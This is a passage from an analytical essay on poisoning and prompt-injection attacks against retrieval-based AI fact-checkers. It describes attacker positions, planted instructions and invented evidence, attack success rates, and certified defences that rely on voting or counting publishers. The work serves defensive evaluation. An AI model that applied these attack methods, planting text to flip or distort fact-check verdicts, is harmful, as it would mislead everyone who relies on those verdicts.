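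An attacker can also corrupt the justification without changing the label. Wu and colleagues measure how often a successful attack comes with a deceptive justification, but they count an attack as successful only if it flips the label. Their measure therefore misses misleading justifications for correct verdicts. To catch these, a tester would have to compare the facts and sources included in justifications generated with and without the planted text.

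### The author of the claim and the author of a source

An attacker who writes the claim controls text that the system has to read, and needs neither a website nor a good search ranking. Liu and colleagues count 38 attacks of this kind, compared with 13 on evidence. One replaces specific names with general terms, so that "Harvard University" becomes "university" and the search finds less. Another rewrites claims in chatty language, which reduced the share of relevant pages one search tool found from 90% to 72.2%. But this attacker can't change the evidence, and vague wording may make the claim less useful as propaganda.

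The author of a source has to get a page into the search results, but that page can then affect verdicts on claims that other people wrote. The water company is an example, because residents word their own questions about lead. A politician defending a false statement could control both the claim and a source, wording the statement to match a page that supporters had planted.

In Fasolino's experiment, the attacker has a third position and alters passages after the search has found them, for instance through a compromised cache or by editing a stored document. This isolates the effect of false text on the model but leaves out the work of getting that text retrieved, so a test from this position doesn't measure how often a stranger's web page would change a verdict.

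### Budget, knowledge and timing

Researchers often report the number of passages an attacker can plant as a share of the collection searched, but that share depends mostly on the collection's size. Wu and colleagues planted one to five passages per claim, which was less than one in a million, while He and colleagues planted about eight, which was 1%. A threat model should therefore also state how many of the retrieved passages the attacker controls.

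These two attackers also know different things. Only He and colleagues' attacker can query the real system and read its reasons. That assumption fits a public fact-checker that explains its verdicts to any user.

It is hard to say how much a fact-checker's justification helps an attacker. On DEFAME at the 1% budget, Fact2Fiction inverted 42.4% of verdicts when the attacker used the justification both to write false answers and to divide the planted texts among the questions. The rate fell to 40.9% when the attacker wrote the answers without the justification, and to 34.6% when the attacker used the justification for the answers but spread the texts evenly. Each test removed only one use of the justification, so neither gives the success rate against a system that hides its reasons completely.

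A verdict can outlast the planted text that caused it. If the company's invented retest is online during the check, a system that reuses earlier fact-checks might store "refuted" and keep returning it after the company deletes the page. An unwanted payment also outlasts the attack, but it happens once, while a stored verdict can mislead everyone who asks later.

Storing verdicts can also protect them. In He and colleagues' test, each system had already judged every claim correctly, so a system that stored its first verdict would have been safe until it rechecked the claim. An attacker who expects verdicts to be stored has a reason to act before the first check, and perhaps before honest sources have published anything.

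### Inverted verdicts and wrong verdicts

What a tester counts depends on the attacker's goal. Besides an attack success rate, which covers only complete inversions of the verdict, He and colleagues report a system fail rate for any incorrect verdict, including "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence". The table gives both rates for the 1% budget, along with the share of wrong verdicts that counting only inversions would miss.

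| System and planted text | Inverted | Wrong in any way | Missed by counting inversions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEFAME, instruction | 19.3% | 39.4% | 51% |
| DEFAME, Fact2Fiction | 42.4% | 55.8% | 24% |
| InFact, instruction | 16.1% | 29.6% | 46% |
| InFact, Fact2Fiction | 46.0% | 65.3% | 30% |
| Simple, instruction | 34.7% | 42.6% | 19% |
| Simple, Fact2Fiction | 43.4% | 68.3% | 36% |

Counting inversions alone misses about half of DEFAME's wrong verdicts under planted instructions. The missed share varies too much for a fixed correction factor, so a tester has to record all four labels.

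But some of these verdicts might have been wrong on a second run even without an attack. He and colleagues ran the language models at a temperature of 1.0, which allows considerable randomness, and report no rerun of the same claims without planted text, so readers can't separate ordinary errors from those the attack caused. If a clean rerun had got 15% of the claims wrong, for example, the instruction would account for about 24 of the 39 percentage points.

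Two details in the paper make this a real concern. The share of wrong verdicts under the instruction stayed between 37.5% and 39.4% while the budget rose eightfold. This could be because much of it was background error, but it could also be because the instruction's share of the retrieved passages hardly rose. PoisonedRAG also inverted 33.5% of DEFAME's verdicts at 1% in the main comparison but 25.2% in a later one, apparently with the same models, and He and colleagues don't explain the difference.

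Random errors probably produce "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence" more often than the opposite verdict. If so, they raise the count of wrong verdicts more than the count of inversions, and part of the gap between the two counts comes from random error rather than the attack.

Fasolino shows how much a missing control can matter. In an earlier version of his paper, a rounding formula always corrupted at least one passage, so even the published "no attack" baseline included corrupted text. He reran the experiment with a true control. Of the questions the model had answered correctly from clean passages, it failed on 0.4% when the passages were unchanged, 35.7% when one of the three was false, 54.0% when two were false, and 72.0% when all three were false.

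Fasolino's control also separates changes in wording from changes in correctness. Identical prompts produced identical text in only 88.4% of runs, but just one answer in 147 changed from right to wrong. DEFAME can vary more between runs because it plans its own searches and ran at a higher temperature than Fasolino's 0.1, so his 0.4% can't serve as DEFAME's missing baseline.

The same experiment supports counting missing verdicts as well as inverted ones. With all three passages corrupted, the model declined to commit in 62.9% of its answers and repeated a planted falsehood in only 15.2%. The test used one small model and 37 distinct questions, so the exact rates may not hold for other models or questions.

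### Bounding the number of hostile sources

Attack tests cover only the attacks someone thought to try, but a proof can cover every possible planted text, provided the attacker stays within a stated limit. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gave the first such proof for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers from documents found by a search.

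In the bounded-corruption model, the search returns k passages and the attacker controls at most k′ of them. The attacker can write anything in those passages, place them anywhere in the ranking, and know everything about the system, including the model's weights and the user's question. The defence has the model read each passage separately, as in the map-reduce pattern, and then combines the answers. When the possible answers form a short fixed list, as a fact-checker's labels do, the defence can combine them by vote.

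A hostile passage can corrupt only the reader that processes it, so it controls only one vote. The proof holds whatever the passage contains, so it covers both the water company's hidden instruction and its invented retest.

Suppose a search finds ten sources, eight that support a claim and two that refute it. In the worst case, each hostile source replaces a supporting one and counts as a vote to refute the claim.

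| Hostile sources | Support | Refute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 2 | Supported |
| 1 | 7 | 3 | Supported |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | Supported |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | Tie |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | Refuted |

Each replacement takes a vote from one side and gives one to the other, so the margin falls by two. The verdict is safe in the worst case only if

original margin > 2k′

Here the original margin is six, which is more than 2 × 2 but not more than 2 × 3. An attacker needs three hostile sources to get the verdict withheld and four to reverse it.

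Xiang and colleagues use a slightly more precise rule. They remove the last k′ passages from the clean results and count the rest, because planted passages push the lowest-ranked honest ones out of the results. The verdict is certain if the winner's lead among the remaining passages exceeds k′. If the attacker plants two passages and both lost votes were supporters, the count is 6 to 2, and a lead of four is enough. If the attacker plants three and all three lost votes were supporters, the count is 5 to 2, and the lead is too small. If the two dissenters rank last, they are removed first, and the verdict withstands four planted passages.

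An operator sees only the votes that come in, some of which may be hostile, but can apply the same arithmetic to them. If the observed margin exceeds 2k′, then k′ hostile sources can't have changed the winner. When the observed vote is 8 to 2, the operator can rule out that two hostile sources changed the winner. The operator can't rule this out at 6 to 4, even when the verdict is still correct, as in the example.

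Xiang and colleagues tested the defence on 100 multiple-choice questions with ten passages, one of them hostile. It guaranteed correct answers to 69% or 71% of the questions, depending on the model. With no attack, the same models answered 78% and 81% correctly. For short free-text answers, where a simple vote doesn't work, the guaranteed share was only 26–38%, and it fell to zero when half the passages were hostile. An attack may still fail on questions the guarantee doesn't cover.

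### What later proofs add

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) replaces the vote with a search for agreement. The model answers from each document separately, and a smaller model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another, and prefers higher-ranked documents if two sets are equally large.

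If the contradiction detector never errs, this method recovers exactly the honest documents as long as fewer than half are hostile. With a fallible detector, the proof holds only if at most a fifth are hostile. The probability that a hostile document gets through then shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows.

The proof also assumes limits on the detector's error rates. With ten documents, two of them hostile, the detector must wrongly report a contradiction between two honest answers less than about 6% of the time. The detector Shen and colleagues use scored about 91% on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. Those scores combine several kinds of error, so they don't show whether the detector meets the condition, but they suggest that any margin is small.

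Shen and colleagues expect contradictions because their attacker wants a specific answer that honest documents wouldn't support. This assumption doesn't fit an attacker who wants only to corrupt the justification. Such an attacker could acknowledge that the lead level is over the limit but call the excess harmless, which may not contradict anything in the honest pages.

In *RAGSentinel*, Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) filter documents by comparing a separate language model's internal state before and after it reads each one. They prove that the filter keeps only honest documents if most of the documents are honest and the hostile ones shift the model's state in a sufficiently different direction. They acknowledge that not every false document will cause such a shift. In the example of the invented retest, the model's state can show that the company's page disagrees with the others, but not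 that the company is lying.

Tan and colleagues apply the majority condition to combinations of texts. From K retrieved texts they form every possible subset of n, and require that more than half the subsets contain no hostile text. If ε texts are hostile, the condition is

C(K − ε, n) > ½ × C(K, n)

where C(K, n) is the number of ways to choose n texts from K. Ten texts make 45 pairs. With two hostile texts, 28 pairs are clean, which is a majority. With three, only 21 are clean, and the condition fails. This happens to be the same limit as in the 8-to-2 vote.

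Their theorem bounds how far the attacker can move the combined text in a numerical space that represents meaning. It doesn't bound the answer, so a small movement could still change a close verdict. In one of their experiments, with a fifth of the retrieved texts poisoned, the defence reduced the attack success rate to 1% at 71% accuracy, an encouraging result that the theorem alone doesn't guarantee.

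### Eight passages out of 820

All these proofs need an honest majority among the retrieved texts. In Fact2Fiction, about eight planted passages in a store of roughly 820 (1%) made up 64.8% of what DEFAME retrieved, so none of the guarantees would apply.

The attack worked because each search returned only the five passages closest in meaning to the query, so eight passages written to match likely queries could fill all five results. Adding legitimate passages to the store wouldn't help much if they matched the query less closely.

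Fact2Fiction inverted 46.0% of InFact's verdicts, although the planted passages made up only 25.4% of what InFact retrieved. This doesn't contradict the proofs, because InFact doesn't isolate its sources and take a vote. But voting might not have prevented the inversions either, since planted passages can be a minority overall and still a majority for the question that decides the verdict. Suppose a system retrieves five passages for each of four questions, and five of the twenty (25%) are planted. If three of those are retrieved for the deciding question, they outvote the two honest passages there. Fact2Fiction deliberately concentrates its texts on the most important questions, so the bound has to hold for each question separately.

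Xiang and colleagues justify a small k′ by arguing that an attacker is unlikely to capture most of the top results in a trusted search engine. Shen and colleagues agree, citing more than two decades of work against manipulated rankings. The attacker in He and colleagues' study did not have to overcome such defences, because the passages went straight into the store and the search ranked them by similarity alone. The 64.8% figure may therefore be too pessimistic for a checker that uses a major search engine, but it is a fair warning for one that collects pages in advance and ranks them only by meaning.

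The two groups disagree about how far to trust rankings after that. Shen and colleagues treat a high rank as a sign of reliability, while Xiang and colleagues don't use rank or date as evidence because attackers can manipulate both. The more cautious view seems right for a local claim, because few pages cover old-town water pipes and the water company's page would rank well even without manipulation.

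### Counting publishers

A bound on the number of hostile passages is weak when one party can write as many as it likes. The operator could count publishers instead, by giving all of a publisher's passages to one isolated reader with a single vote. Xiang and colleagues already let several passages share a reader, and their counting argument carries over if k′ is the number of hostile publishers. Eight passages on the water company's website would then get one vote in total.

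The limit has to apply during the search. If the company's passages fill eight of the ten places and the operator merges them afterwards, other publishers still get only two. The search should therefore return the ten best publishers rather than the ten best passages.

Even separate publishers may not be independent. In the earlier vote of 8 to 2, suppose the company issues a press release about its invented retest and three newspapers reprint it in good faith. If these four pages replace four supporters, the vote becomes 4 to 6. The bound with k′ = 1 implies a safe verdict because only one source is hostile, but the reprints bring the attacker's votes to four.

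Merging copies would fix this, but it also reduces the number of honest votes. Suppose the university's page about the tap water compares its measurements with the legal limit, the newspaper reports the university's findings, and the forum thread discusses the newspaper article. The health department's notice gives only the limit and the company's page has only its map, so the vote is 3 to 0 for "supported". If the company adds the invented retest, the vote becomes 3 to 1, which still looks secure. But the three supporting sources all rely on one set of measurements, so the vote is 1 to 1 when counted by original evidence.

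The second count describes the evidence more accurately, though it produces a worse verdict. The operator can see from it, but not from a count of pages, that nobody has confirmed the university's result and that one more independent test would be valuable.

Deciding which sources count as independent takes judgment, and attackers can exploit the rules. One company can own several websites under different names. A forum has one address but thousands of authors, so allowing one vote per address leaves most of them out, while allowing one per account gives extra votes to anyone who opens extra accounts. Newspapers don't always say that a story came from a press release. Software can look for shared wording, but a language model can rewrite the same false report in a different style for each site.

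Voting can't protect a claim that has only one honest source. The original margin is then at most one, but it must be more than two to survive even one hostile source in the worst case. Xiang and colleagues accept this limit and note that people with only such evidence couldn't answer reliably either.

Fact-checkers often have to settle such claims anyway. The Reserve Bank of India's website was the only good evidence against the banknote rumour, and a vote among sources would have given it no more weight than any site repeating the rumour. For claims like this, the threat model has to cover who controls the one source in a position to know, and whether an attacker could impersonate it. That source may also have the strongest reason to mislead the checker. For example, the water company publishes the most complete map of the old town's pipes, so the checker may have to rely on it if the verdict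 depends on where the lead pipes are.
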